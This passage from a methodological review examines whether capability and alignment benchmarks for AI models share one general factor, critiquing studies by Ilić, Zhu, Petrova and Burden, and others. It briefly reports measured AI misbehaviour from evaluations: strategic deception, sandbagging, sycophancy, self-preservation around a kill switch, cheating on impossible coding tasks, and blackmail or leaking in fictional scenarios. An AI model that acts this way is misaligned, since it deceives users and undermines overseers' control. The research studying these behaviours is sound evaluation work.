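Ignoring the clusters therefore produced only part of the general factor. In three of these four conditions, more than half of it came from within-cluster correlations among the four factors. A higher-order general factor among individuals would produce the same correlations.

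Strauss and Preacher found a similar pattern in the math and science scores of 8,074 American eighth graders from 211 schools. A bifactor model that ignored the schools had an omega-hierarchical of 0.93 and an ECV of 0.88, which would satisfy every benchmark discussed so far. A model with one factor for differences between schools and separate math and science factors for students also fitted well. But math and science correlated at 0.81 within schools, so the high coefficients were not due to schools alone.

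Among AI models, differences between developers could produce the entire general factor. Suppose developers' overall effort on safety accounts for 36% of the variance in every test of the invented battery, and honesty, corrigibility and sabotage are unrelated among AI models from the same developer. Across all the AI models, the correlations would again be 0.64 between tests in the same group and 0.36 between tests in different groups. Omega-hierarchical and ECV would still be 0.73 and 0.56, even though an honesty test and a corrigibility test would not correlate among AI models from a single developer.

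Strauss and Preacher recommend multilevel factor analysis, which fits one factor model to the differences between clusters and another to the differences within them. Adjusting only the standard errors for clustering, a common shortcut, leaves the loadings unchanged. A cruder method for a small battery is to subtract each developer's average from its AI models' scores and recalculate the correlations. With 24 AI models from six developers, this leaves the equivalent of 18 independent respondents.

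If the correlations remain, differences between developers cannot be their only cause. If they disappear, the result is harder to interpret, because a developer might have given the same goal to all its AI models, and subtracting the average would remove the evidence for that goal along with the effects of general safety effort. Both methods also require the analyst to know which AI models belong to the same cluster. AI models from different developers may share training data or descend from the same open model, which a list of company names would not show.

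### What is practical with a few dozen AI models

The search for pure tests, Bayesian estimation of cross-loadings and full multilevel factor analysis all need hundreds of respondents. Multilevel analysis also needs many clusters, and Strauss and Preacher had data from more than 200 schools. With 24 AI models and 24 or more tests, standard maximum likelihood cannot estimate even ordinary factor models, because it requires a correlation matrix with a positive determinant and the determinant here is zero.

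Adding variants of the same AI models helps less than it seems. Suppose a researcher makes ten variants of each of 24 AI models, and differences between the original models account for 80% of the variance in the scores. By the usual formula for estimating an average from clustered data, the 240 respondents provide as much information as about 240 / (1 + 9 × 0.8) = 29 independent ones.

With a few dozen AI models, a researcher can leave out one AI model at a time and, if most developers have several in the sample, subtract developer averages. The fitting-propensity check doesn't depend on the number of AI models, but it doesn't reduce the sampling error in the real correlations. The S-1 model is too large to estimate reliably from a sample this small, but a researcher can approximate it by averaging the reference tests and correlating that average with each of the other tests. The same approach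 works for tests held out of the original analysis. With 24 AI models, a correlation must exceed about 0.40 to be statistically significant, so this approach could detect only a strong general factor.

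## Capability tests: a bifactor model of 591 language models

Public leaderboards score hundreds or thousands of AI models on the same tests of knowledge and reasoning, so researchers have enough respondents for ordinary factor analysis. *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models* (Ilić, 2023) analyzed 1,232 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's ranking of openly released models. Most of the tests were subject exams from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark with topics from virology to world religions. The tests correlated at 0.84 on average, and one factor accounted for 85% of their variance.

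To see whether the factor depended on the choice of tests, Ilić repeatedly drew 20 tests at random and split them into two batteries of ten. Factor scores from the two batteries correlated at 0.99 on average, a far more stable result than Watts and colleagues found for mental disorders. However, 57 of the 60 tests in the pool came from MMLU, so the two batteries covered different subjects with mostly the same kind of test. TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats popular misconceptions and was the test closest to a measure of honesty, had the lowest loading in the main analysis, at 0.57.

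### From one factor to a bifactor model

In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2024) analyzed the scores of 591 models on 12 tests. They started with 3,862 models and dropped 85% for being too similar to others. All 66 correlations between the tests were positive, ranging from 0.35 to 0.99 with an average of 0.73.

Ilić and Gignac expected a higher-order model with four group factors: reasoning, specialized knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics. They reached a different model in several steps:

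1. The higher-order model gave negative residual variances for two of the group factors, which is impossible.
2. Parallel analysis suggested one factor, but a one-factor model fitted poorly, with a TLI of 0.814.
3. A two-factor model raised the TLI only to 0.870. The factors correlated at 0.78, and one test had a loading of 1.07, a sign of an unstable solution.
4. They then tried a bifactor model with a general factor for all 12 tests and a single group factor for knowledge and reading. They also added correlated residuals for two pairs of tests. One pair was HellaSwag and Winogrande, which both involve completing text sensibly and correlated at 0.95. The other was two history exams, which correlated at 0.97.
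5. The software's list of possible improvements led them to add a third correlated residual, between two mathematics tests.

The final model had a CFI of 0.984 and an RMSEA of 0.089. The RMSEA was above the study's own limit of 0.08, but the model was accepted because its SRMR was only 0.025. General loadings averaged 0.81, the general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance in the individual tests, and the reported omega-hierarchical was 0.94. In human intelligence batteries, the general factor typically accounts for 40% to 50% of the variance, and omega-hierarchical is in the mid to high 0.80s.

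The bifactor model's usual advantage in fit matters less here because the higher-order model failed outright. A bigger weakness is that Ilić and Gignac revised the model in response to the same data they used to judge it.

Measurement explains part of the difference from human batteries. The median test had 300 items and the median reliability was 0.97, so measurement error barely reduced the correlations. Among the six shortest tests, the average correlation was 0.63. The battery was also narrower than a human one. For example, it had no spatial tests.

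### What the extra terms do to the coefficients

Ilić and Gignac do not report ECV, but their average loadings put an upper limit on it. The model has 44 degrees of freedom, which implies seven loadings on the group factor. These loadings average 0.50, so their squares add up to at least 7 × 0.25 = 1.75. The squared loadings on the general factor add up to 7.87, so ECV is at most 7.87 / (7.87 + 1.75) = 0.82.

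The same averages do not reproduce the omega-hierarchical of 0.94. Twelve general loadings averaging 0.81 sum to 9.72, and the square of that sum is 94.5. The entries of the published correlation matrix sum to 108.1, so omega-hierarchical for a total of standardized scores should be about 94.5/108.1, or 0.87. The source of the higher figure is unclear, but both values are well above the benchmark of 0.70.

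The three correlated residuals also raise ECV, because ECV counts only variance that belongs to a factor. In the invented nine-test battery, an analyst could replace the three group factors with correlated residuals of 0.28 for every pair of tests in the same group. The new model would reproduce the correlations just as well, but the general factor would be the only factor, so ECV would rise from 0.56 to 1. Omega-hierarchical would stay at 0.73 as long as the analyst divided by the full variance of the total score.

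*Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) also reports a single general factor on Hugging Face data, and residual correlations between benchmarks. One of these correlations is between GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The paper attributes it to both benchmarks requiring models to retrieve and apply knowledge, an explanation that could equally well describe a group factor.

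Using only one group factor affects what the general factor means. Of the seven tests on the group factor, six are presumably the knowledge and reading tests, and the seventh is probably HellaSwag, given its correlation with Winogrande. The other five tests all involve mathematics and have no group factor of their own, so they define the general factor much as a reference group does in an S-1 model. It is therefore unsurprising that a mathematics test has the highest general loading, 0.96. Ilić and Gignac note that arithmetic is a strong indicator of general intelligence in humans too, but the structure of their model would have raised the mathematics tests' general loadings anyway.

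The choice of reference group would probably have had little effect on the size of the general factor. If the five mathematics tests and the seven others formed two clean groups, with equal loadings throughout and a correlation of 0.78 between the group factors, ECV would be 0.77 with mathematics as the reference and 0.84 with the other group. The general factor would be large either way, but it would represent mathematical ability in the first case and mostly knowledge and reading in the second.

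### General ability or achievement?

Ilić and Gignac ask in their title whether the general factor indicates artificial general intelligence or achievement. Intelligence here means the capacity to solve unfamiliar problems, whereas achievement is what a model has learned from training on similar material. They leave the question open, but cite psychologist Douglas Detterman's proposal to give AI systems new intelligence tests written by experts, with no data or algorithms added for those tests after they are written.

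The correlations don't show which explanation is right, because both would produce them. Training on more and better text may improve a model's reasoning, its knowledge of exam topics, or both, and in each case all the scores will rise together. Tests of behavior have the same problem. An AI model might do well on honesty and corrigibility tests because its training covered similar scenarios, without having a goal that would guide it in unfamiliar ones.

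### Adjusting for model size

General factor scores in Ilić and Gignac's study correlated at 0.54 with the number of parameters, the values that a model learns in training. Kearns (2025) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the general factor is best explained as a proxy for model size. The evidence comes from 4,395 models and 19 tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning and language problems.

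For each task, Kearns fitted an S-shaped curve that predicted scores from the logarithm of the number of parameters, then correlated the parts of the scores that the curves did not predict. The average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and the first eigenvalue fell from 11.70 to 9.34. By the partial correlation formula, the average would fall by the same amount if size correlated at 0.55 with every task:

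(0.64 − 0.55²) / (1 − 0.55²) = 0.48

Size therefore explains a substantial part of the pattern, but three-quarters of the average correlation remains. The remainder could come from other differences in training, such as the amount and quality of the text.

The largest factor explains much less in Kearns's preferred model than in an ordinary five-factor model because the preferred model uses transformed scores, not because it includes size. In the ordinary model, the largest factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the factors explained. In the preferred model, the largest two accounted for 41% and 36%. The transformation stretches out differences near the top of the scale and near the level of guessing. When Kearns transformed the scores but left size out, the shares were almost the same, at 41% and 37%.

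The factors in these models can also correlate, so a general factor could appear in those correlations even if no single factor dominates. The 41% is therefore weak evidence for Kearns's claim that the dominant factor is illusory.

### Adjusting for release date

Developers of the strongest models rarely publish parameter counts, so Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, adjusted for release date instead. The data came from a July 2026 snapshot of a leaderboard run by the company Artificial Analysis. Zhu counted each reasoning or effort setting of a model as a separate configuration, and 96 configurations had complete scores on 12 benchmarks. Four of the 12 were economic benchmarks, which imitate paid professional work or tasks that require software tools. Zhu wanted to know whether these four benchmarks measured anything beyond general capability.

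Parallel analysis retained one factor. The first eigenvalue was 9.53, above the 1.79 expected from random data, while the second was 0.91, below its threshold of 1.57. Zhu measured the first factor's dominance by its share of the variance that all the extracted factors explain, which is the first-factor version of ECV. This share is always 100% when only one factor is extracted, so Zhu extracted three. They accounted for 7.79, 2.34 and 0.32 units of variance, giving the first factor a share of 7.79 / 10.45 = 74.5%.

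Even with three factors, the first factor's share of the common variance depends on how the software positions them. Zhu's estimation method gives more weight to tests with little unique variance, so its first factor doesn't necessarily explain the most variance. The first principal component has an eigenvalue of 9.53, of which about 0.13 is unique variance. If the same three factors were repositioned to make the first as large as possible, it would account for about 9.40 of the 10.45 units of common variance, or 90%. Zhu's other analyses also gave higher shares: 94.5% with rank correlations, 91.8% after transforming the scores, and 90.2% with one configuration per model.

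To adjust for release date, Zhu fitted a straight line predicting each benchmark score from the date, subtracted the predictions, and repeated the factor analysis. The first factor's share fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. This drop of 14.9 points (95% interval −5.3 to 32.7) was just below the 15 points that Zhu had set in advance as the threshold for a substantial effect. With one configuration per model, the drop was 24.1 points. Zhu had based the threshold partly on a drop from 72% to 41% reported by Kearns, misreading it as the effect of adjusting for size. Zhu later acknowledged the mistake but kept the threshold.

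A change in this share is a poor measure of how much release date matters. Suppose a battery has only one factor, its tests have an average correlation of 0.79 (the average in Zhu's data), and release date accounts for 40% of the variance in every test. Adjusting for date would lower the average correlation to (0.79 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) = 0.65, but the first factor's share would stay at 100%. Kearns's comparison of average correlations is more informative, as is Zhu's finding that release date predicts about half of the variance in the first factor's scores.

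Researchers can also reduce the influence of release date by comparing models released close together. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) did this with four benchmarks and found that the first principal component accounted for 92% of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64% among models from September 2024 onward. Krakauer warns that release order inflates the correlations, because early models do badly on every benchmark and later ones do well. But the two periods contained only eight and four models, respectively. With four models, even unrelated scores would give a large first component, so the drop is weak evidence that general capability is splitting into separate abilities.

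### Predicting one test from the others

Zhu also tested whether several factors predict a benchmark better than a single overall score does:

1. Set one benchmark aside as the target and divide the configurations into five parts.
2. Fit a three-factor model to the other 11 benchmarks, using four of the parts, and calculate each configuration's factor scores.
3. Use the same four parts to learn how the factor scores relate to the target, then predict the target in the fifth part.
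4. Repeat until every part has served as the fifth, and do the same with the plain average of the 11 benchmarks in place of the factor scores.

Because the target and the fifth part are not used to estimate the factors, extra factors that fit only noise should not improve the predictions. Zhu used ridge regression, a linear method that discourages large weights. The plain average predicted 77% of the variance in the four economic benchmarks, and three factors raised this to 81%. The average squared error fell by 0.037, with a 95% interval from 0.019 to 0.055. Predictions of the eight other benchmarks improved slightly more, so the gain was not specific to the economic benchmarks.

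Parallel analysis had retained only one factor, but the large first eigenvalue made it very unlikely to retain a second. The 12 eigenvalues must add up to 12, so a first eigenvalue of 9.53 left only 2.47 for the other 11. The second would have needed almost two-thirds of that to reach its threshold of 1.57, which comes from random data without a strong first factor, where much more variance remains for the later eigenvalues. Ilić and Gignac's battery had a similar problem. Its first eigenvalue must have been at least 9.0, and parallel analysis suggested one factor even though a one-factor model fitted badly.

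The prediction test has its own weakness because a plain average gives every benchmark the same weight. Even if a single factor caused all the correlations, benchmarks with higher loadings should get more weight. A regression on three factor scores can make that adjustment and may beat the average for that reason alone. The improvement grew from 0.021 with two factors to 0.059 with five, but Zhu did not include the score from a one-factor model in the comparison. Zhu did test the first of the three factors on its own, and it predicted only 11% of the variance. That result can't replace the missing comparison, because the factors were rotated and the scoring method removed much of what the first factor shared with the other two.

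Similar pairs of benchmarks could also explain some of the gain. The battery included two versions of Terminal-Bench, which tests work in a computer's command line. When one was the target, a factor that drew heavily on the other would help predict it, much as Ilić and Gignac's two history exams would help predict each other.

The result reversed when Zhu replaced ridge regression with decision-tree methods, which predict by repeatedly splitting the data into groups. With three factors instead of the average, the squared error rose by 0.23 for a random forest and by 0.18 for gradient boosting, both several times larger than the improvement under ridge regression. The likely reason is that trees need many splits to approximate a weighted sum of three scores, and each round had fewer than 80 configurations to learn from. The tree methods also predicted less accurately than ridge regression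 from the plain average. The reversal is therefore weak evidence for a single factor, but it shows that the apparent number of useful factors can depend on the prediction method.

### Lessons for tests of behavior

A trend over time could produce a strong general factor in behavior too, as differences between developers could in the previous section's example. In the invented battery, a correlation of 0.60 between release date and every test would be enough to produce all the correlations between groups. Adjusting for date or size is therefore a useful check, but like subtracting developer averages, it can remove evidence of a goal if newer or larger AI models pursue that goal more strongly.

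The capability studies also show why a percentage for the general factor means little on its own. The table lists the main figures. For Kearns and Zhu, the share of all variance comes from the first eigenvalue.

| Study | AI models or configurations | Share of all variance | Share of common variance | Factors in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić | 1,232 | 85% | 100% by construction | 1 |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 66% | At most 82% | 1 general, 1 group |
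| Kearns | 4,395 | 62% | 72% | 5 |
| Zhu | 96 | 79% | 74.5% | 3 |

The shares of common variance are not comparable, because each depends on how many factors the researcher extracted and how the software rotated them. A researcher studying behavior could guarantee an ECV of 100% by extracting only one factor, or by treating every remaining correlation as a correlated residual. To prevent this, the researcher should choose the number of factors and which residuals may correlate before seeing the data, and report how ECV changes under other reasonable choices.

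## Alignment behaviors: one dominant component across 24 models

Petrova and Burden applied the approach of the leaderboard studies to behavior instead of capability. They concluded that alignment, meaning how reliably an AI model behaves as people would want, is a "unified construct" comparable to general intelligence. The correlations are much stronger than chance would produce. But most of the variation in scores is between developers, so differences in their overall safety efforts could explain the pattern as well as a shared disposition could.

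### Scenarios and judge

Both researchers work at Prolific, a company that recruits participants for online studies. Their battery has 904 scenarios for 37 behaviors in six categories:

| Category | Behaviors | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 8 | 217 |
| Safety | 5 | 104 |
| Non-manipulation | 8 | 239 |
| Robustness | 3 | 75 |
| Corrigibility | 5 | 103 |
| Scheming | 8 | 166 |

In many scenarios, a simulated user puts increasing pressure on the AI model over a conversation. In one, a founder wants help polishing the financial projections of a subscription business that loses $90 on every customer. If the model objects, the founder replies that WeWork and Uber lost money for years too. If it objects again, the founder mentions $2 million in funding and a co-founder from the startup program Y Combinator. Another AI model, Claude Opus 4.5, then grades the conversation from 1 to 5 against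 criteria written for that scenario.

To check Claude's reliability as the judge, Petrova and Burden had five participants grade each of 50 transcripts. The participants' average scores correlated at 0.84 with Claude's. Agreement on which faults a response had was lower, at only 0.11 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Prolific's public *Alignment Leaderboard* reports 0.33 for this agreement and notes that faults were less common, which lowers the figure.

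They also had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro grade about 450 transcripts. Both rated Claude models above other AI models by at least as much as the Claude judge did, so Claude's favoritism toward its own models doesn't explain their lead. But all three judges might give higher grades for the same cautious tone, and a judge's general impression of an AI model could raise that model's grades on every behavior. A researcher could test for the second problem by having one judge grade half the behaviors and a different judge grade the rest, then looking only at correlations between the two halves.

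### The case for a unified construct

The 24 AI models' average scores ranged from 2.92 for Mistral Large 3 to 4.66 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Of the 666 correlations between behaviors, 95.3% were positive, and the mean correlation was 0.54. The first principal component accounted for 60.2% of the variance and the second for 7.8%. Parallel analysis retained only the first, whose eigenvalue of 22.28 was above the threshold of 5.34. Cronbach's alpha was 0.978. Every behavior loaded positively on the first component except self-preservation, which loaded at −0.113.

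Petrova and Burden acknowledge that 24 AI models are too few for 37 behaviors, but argue that the structure is probably robust because several indicators agree. If they are right, developers could test a few behaviors as proxies for the rest, training on one behavior might improve others, and a general score might predict untested behavior. They also caution that some behaviors had scores near the maximum, that the scenarios are in English and mostly reflect Western norms, and that similar training for several objectives could produce the same correlations. They call replication with more AI models essential.

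### How independent the indicators are

The indicators agree because they nearly all follow from the mean correlation. With 37 behaviors and a mean of 0.54, alpha has to be

37 × 0.54 / (1 + 36 × 0.54) = 19.98 / 20.44 = 0.978

which is exactly the published value. Alpha therefore adds no evidence.

The first component is almost as predictable. Its eigenvalue must be at least 1 + 36 × 0.54 = 20.44, or 55.2% of the variance, whatever the pattern of the individual correlations. The observed 60.2% is only five percentage points above this minimum, and both figures are far above the parallel analysis threshold.

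The first component is also practically the same as a plain average, so calling it a general alignment factor just renames the average score. The published loadings sum to 27.42, and the variance of the total standardized score is about 756, so the component correlates with the total at 27.42 / √756 = 0.997.

Parallel analysis rules out chance as an explanation. Even if models from the same developer were so similar that the 24 counted as only nine independent respondents, one per developer, random data would give a first eigenvalue of roughly 10, less than half the observed value.

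### Group factors that one component could hide

A principal component analysis with one component has no group factors, so it can't be used to calculate omega-hierarchical or ECV. The mean correlation doesn't determine them either. The table shows three invented structures for 37 behaviors, all with a mean correlation of 0.54 and an alpha of 0.978. The second structure uses the battery's six categories as groups. The third splits the behaviors into groups of 18 and 19 and assumes that all behaviors load equally on the general factor.

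| Structure | Correlation within groups | Correlation between groups | Second eigenvalue | Omega-hierarchical | ECV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One factor | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.5 | 0.98 | 100% |
| Six groups | 0.75 | 0.50 | 2.3 | 0.90 | 67% |
| Two groups | 0.75 | 0.34 | 7.8 | 0.62 | 45% |

The observed second eigenvalue was 2.9, which makes two large groups very unlikely. It can't distinguish between the other two structures, because the table's eigenvalues leave out sampling error, which with 24 respondents would raise the 0.5 to about 2 and the 2.3 to 3 or more.

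Parallel analysis is not much help here. In random data of this size, a second eigenvalue can reach about 4, so the method would usually retain one component even if all six groups were real. *Permutation methods for factor analysis and PCA* (Dobriban, 2017) proves that, for certain models with many variables, parallel analysis reliably selects large components but not smaller ones. *Selecting the number of components in PCA via random signflips* (2020) simulates data with two real signals, where two versions of parallel analysis found only the stronger signal when the other was too weak relative to it.

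*Deterministic parallel analysis* (2017) calls this shadowing. The method treats a very large first factor as part of the noise, so it sets the threshold for the next factor too high. The paper proposes subtracting the first factor before testing for a second. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Dimension under Heavy-Tailed and Mixed-Signals* (2026) still describes existing versions of parallel analysis as sensitive to large signals.

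The published figures allow a rough version of the remedy. The first component leaves 39.8% of the variance unexplained, and reducing the threshold of 5.34 in proportion gives 2.1. The second component, at 2.9, would pass. However, the unexplained variance ranges from 7% for strategic deception to 99% for self-preservation, and this unevenness raises the threshold, perhaps to nearly 2.9, so the second component might pass or fail under the full calculation.

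The individual correlations offer some support for a broad factor, since four of the five highest are between behaviors in different categories. For example, goal stability, a corrigibility behavior, correlates at 0.928 with avoiding coercive persuasion, a non-manipulation behavior. Other pairs are weaker evidence. Deception and strategic deception correlate at 0.932, but they are similar behaviors, even though the first is categorized under honesty and the second under non-manipulation.

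### Why standard factor models are unavailable

Subtracting each behavior's average leaves at most 23 independent rows of data from the 24 models, so the 37-by-37 correlation matrix has a rank of at most 23 and at least 14 zero eigenvalues. A regression could therefore usually predict any behavior perfectly from the other 36, regardless of what the behaviors measure.

The determinant is therefore also zero, which rules out maximum likelihood and the usual chi-square, CFI, RMSEA and BIC comparisons for all 37 behaviors at once. Principal components still work, and so do methods such as minimum residual extraction, which finds the loadings that reproduce the correlations as closely as possible. Removing the limit would require at least 38 AI models, because adding scenarios would make each score more precise but leave the rank unchanged.

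Running the same AI models repeatedly doesn't solve the problem either. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) used many runs per AI model to analyze a 240-item questionnaire. It then repeated the analysis with one average per AI model, and all five factors matched the originals almost perfectly. Variation between runs is therefore unlikely to have produced the factors. But both analyses used the same 25 AI models, so the match doesn't show whether a different 25 would produce the same factors.

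### What the loadings suggest

The highest loadings belong to strategic deception and preference falsification (misrepresenting one's own capabilities and limitations), both at 0.963, followed by deception and manipulation resistance. Loadings exceed 0.80 for 21 of the 37 behaviors. The goal hypothesis requires broad loadings like these, but they don't indicate a particular goal. Sycophancy loads at 0.885, for example, although an AI model with the goal of protecting its own influence has no obvious reason to flatter a founder about a pitch deck. A tendency to give in to insistent users would explain that loading and would also lower scores on many of the other scenarios that use escalating pressure.

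Self-preservation matters most for a goal of this kind, and Petrova and Burden appear to have misread its loading. They write that AI models with high general scores show less self-preserving behavior. But in their scoring guide, a high self-preservation score means accepting human control. For example, when a user asks whether the AI model would like its kill switch removed, a response that clearly supports keeping the switch scores 5. Unless they reversed the scores before the analysis, a negative loading means that AI models with higher general scores did slightly worse on these scenarios.

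The loading is too small to support either reading. With 24 models, a correlation of −0.113 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.49 to 0.30. The loading still counts against the idea that the component reflects a goal of avoiding shutdown, which should produce a large positive loading.

Some other low loadings are harder to interpret because nearly all the AI models did well. Corrigibility, or accepting valid corrections, has a loading of 0.468, which might be low because the best and worst AI models were only 0.72 points apart. Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, has the lowest positive loading, 0.232, and scores on it were also near the maximum.

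### How much of the component is capability

For 19 of the models, Petrova and Burden compared the component with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many capability benchmarks into one score. The correlation was 0.72, so the index and the component share about 52% of their variance. With only 19 models, the 95% interval for the correlation is about 0.39 to 0.88, which corresponds to a shared variance of about 16% to 78%.

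Partial correlation gives an idea of what would remain. Suppose capability is related to each behavior only through the component. Two typical behaviors, correlated at 0.54 with each other, would then each correlate at about 0.53 with capability, and controlling for it would leave

(0.54 − 0.53²) / (1 − 0.53²) = 0.36

The ends of the interval give 0.50 and 0.21, so capability alone is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. Even at 0.36, alpha would be 0.95 and the first component would account for at least 38% of the variance.

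The remaining correlation could still reflect safety training, the judge's preferences, or abilities that the index doesn't measure. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, recommend stating what a capability adjustment omits. Their own adjustment used two knowledge tests, which do not cover planning or tool use. Adjusting for capability could also remove part of the evidence for a real goal.

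The overlap also varies widely between batteries. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether AI models resort to dangerous tools under pressure, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and a popular ranking of general ability. Wang and colleagues found that more knowledgeable models were more likely to blackmail or leak information in fictional scenarios. The correlation between knowledge and safe behavior was −0.44 among 21 models, but only −0.16 after they expanded the sample to 40.

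### How much of the component is the developer

A bigger problem is that most of the component's variance seems to lie between developers. The component is practically the average score, and differences between the nine developers account for about 85% of the variance in the published overall scores. Assigning the AI models to developers at random would give about 35%. Anthropic and OpenAI models take the top five places, and Mistral models take the bottom three.

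Uneven safety training or a goal shared by one company's AI models could be responsible. Wang and colleagues still found differences between developers after adjusting for knowledge, so capability probably isn't the only reason. The developer accounted for roughly a third of the remaining variation in the blackmail and leaking scenarios and over half of it in resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training.

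*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) avoids this problem by comparing models from one developer, OpenAI's o3 to GPT-5.5, on a large set of alignment evaluations. The mean correlation was only 0.107, and the first component explained 28.2% of the variance, compared with 15.3% to 20.8% in random data. Both figures are higher than chance would produce, but the common element is much weaker than in Petrova and Burden's data.

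Removing differences between developers is one possible reason. Another is that the OpenAI evaluations have more varied formats and grading methods, so a shared judge or a shared style of scenario has less influence. The two studies differ in too many ways to tell how much each reason contributes.

### Training experiments and other batteries

Jagadeesh and colleagues also tested whether good behavior spreads. They replaced 5% of a model's usual training data with health conversations that rewarded beneficial behavior, and compared it with a model trained for the same amount of computing time on standard data. The model trained on the health data did better on 17 of 19 evaluations, and 14 of those differences were statistically significant. Improvements outside health included less cheating on impossible coding tasks and less deception in the model's written reasoning.

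Differences between developers cannot explain this result, so it supports a connection between behaviors inside an AI model better than a correlation does. However, the training on health conversations rewarded several traits, such as honesty and openness to correction. The experiment therefore shows that good behavior can spread from one subject to others, but not that training only honesty would improve corrigibility. General habits could spread without any goal behind them.

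No one appears to have published the larger replication that Petrova and Burden called for, and factor analyses of other safety tests have found different numbers of factors. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) reports a single dimension in MultiJail, a set of harmful requests in several languages, with a first eigenvalue 7.37 times the second. That is close to Petrova and Burden's ratio of 7.7, but a single dimension is less surprising in MultiJail because it only tests whether AI models refuse harmful requests. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) found three factors in eight safety benchmarks.

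Wang and colleagues had scores for 18 AI models on three agent-safety benchmarks. The median correlation was 0.22, parallel analysis retained no components, and they declined to claim any underlying factor. They also showed that a small sample can mislead, since two of their safety scores correlated at −0.64 among the first seven models but at 0.02 among all 18.

### Reanalyzing the released scores

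Petrova and Burden have released the scores for individual scenarios, so other researchers can estimate the missing coefficients. Grouping the behaviors by category avoids the rank limit:

1. Standardize the 37 behavior scores and average them within each category. The resulting table has 24 rows and six columns.
2. Fit a one-factor model separately to the behaviors in each category, to estimate their loadings on the group factor. No category has more than eight behaviors, so maximum likelihood is possible, though imprecise.
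3. Calculate the 15 correlations between category scores and correct them for measurement error, by dividing each by the square root of the product of the two categories' alphas. In the six-group structure from the earlier table, two categories of eight behaviors would each have an alpha of 0.96. Their scores would correlate at 0.64, and the correction would raise this to 0.67.
4. Fit one general factor to the corrected correlations, apply the Schmid-Leiman transformation, and calculate omega-hierarchical and ECV.
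5. Repeat the whole procedure on bootstrap samples that draw entire developers instead of single AI models. Wang and colleagues did this for a correlation of 0.72 between two measures of harmful compliance, and the interval ran from 0.17 to 0.97.

The categories need checking. Robustness has only three behaviors, so a one-factor model fits them perfectly even if the model is wrong. Self-preservation may not belong with the other corrigibility behaviors. A second analysis could use categories chosen by people who have read the scenarios but have not seen the correlations.

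Omega-hierarchical will probably exceed the 0.70 benchmark in any case, because 84% of the pairs of behaviors are in different categories and the mean correlation is high. ECV is harder to predict. The general loadings in each category would show whether the factor is broad or mostly about deception and manipulation.

The most useful check would be to subtract each developer's average and repeat the analysis. Three developers have only one AI model each and would drop out, leaving 21 models, equivalent to 15 independent respondents. That is too few to estimate coefficients precisely, but enough to detect a fall in the mean correlation from 0.54 to near the 0.107 that Jagadeesh and colleagues found within OpenAI.

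## Safety benchmarks and induced traits: two batteries that gave three factors

Two teams had more respondents than Petrova and Burden, and each settled on three factors instead of one. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues compared 134 AI models on eight safety benchmarks. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) changed each of three models in dozens of ways and measured 19 traits in every variant.

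Finding three factors doesn't rule out a general one. The invented nine-test battery also has three groups of tests, and its omega-hierarchical is 0.73. Whether there is a general factor depends on how the three factors relate to one another, and the two studies provide different amounts of information about that.

### From eight benchmarks to three factors

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues worked in two stages. In the first, they used item response theory to estimate an ability for each AI model on each benchmark. The probability that a model with ability θ gives a safe response to an item is

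P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where b is the item's difficulty and a is its discrimination, or how sharply the item separates models just above its difficulty from those just below it. If b is 0 and a is 2, a model with an ability of 1 responds safely 88% of the time and a model with an ability of −1 does so 12% of the time. If a is only 0.5, the figures are 62% and 38%.

This stage used up to 192 AI models, which is still few for this method. When the researchers used half of the models to pick the 25 most discriminating AdvBench items, those items kept only 28% of their discrimination in the other half. Adding prior distributions that make extreme values less likely raised this to 68%.

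In the second stage, they treated the eight abilities as scores on eight tests and ran an exploratory factor analysis with an oblique rotation on the 134 models with a valid score on every item. One factor explained 47% of the variance, but its RMSEA was 0.32, above the usual limit of 0.06 for a close fit. Two factors explained 69% with a CFI of 0.88, and three explained 77% with a CFI of 0.97. The high CFI for three factors is only modest evidence of a good fit, because three factors leave only seven degrees of freedom with eight tests. RMSEA didn't reach 0.06 for any number of factors.

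| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Scored by | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | Language model | Refusal strictness |
| SORRY-Bench | Refusing harmful requests | Language model | Refusal strictness |
| AHB | Refusing harmful requests | Language model | Refusal strictness |
| OR-Bench-Hard | Answering harmless requests that look harmful | Language model | Refusal strictness, reversed |
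| TruthfulQA | Truthful answers | Text-similarity model | Truthfulness |
| Do-Not-Answer | Refusing harmful requests | Classifier | Truthfulness |
| AdvBench | Refusing harmful requests | String matching | Contextual harm |
| Health-ORSC | Handling health requests that may be harmful in context | String matching | Contextual harm |

The two-stage method assumes that each item measures only one ability. To check this, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues skipped the first stage and fitted models with one to four dimensions directly to 5,055 items. They fitted each one to the responses of four-fifths of the AI models and tested it on the responses of the rest. The log-likelihood of those held-out responses improved by 14,718 with a second dimension, 6,794 with a third and 2,286 with a fourth. BIC was best with two dimensions. One version of parallel analysis also kept only two factors, while another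 kept three. They therefore consider it firm only that there are at least two abilities.

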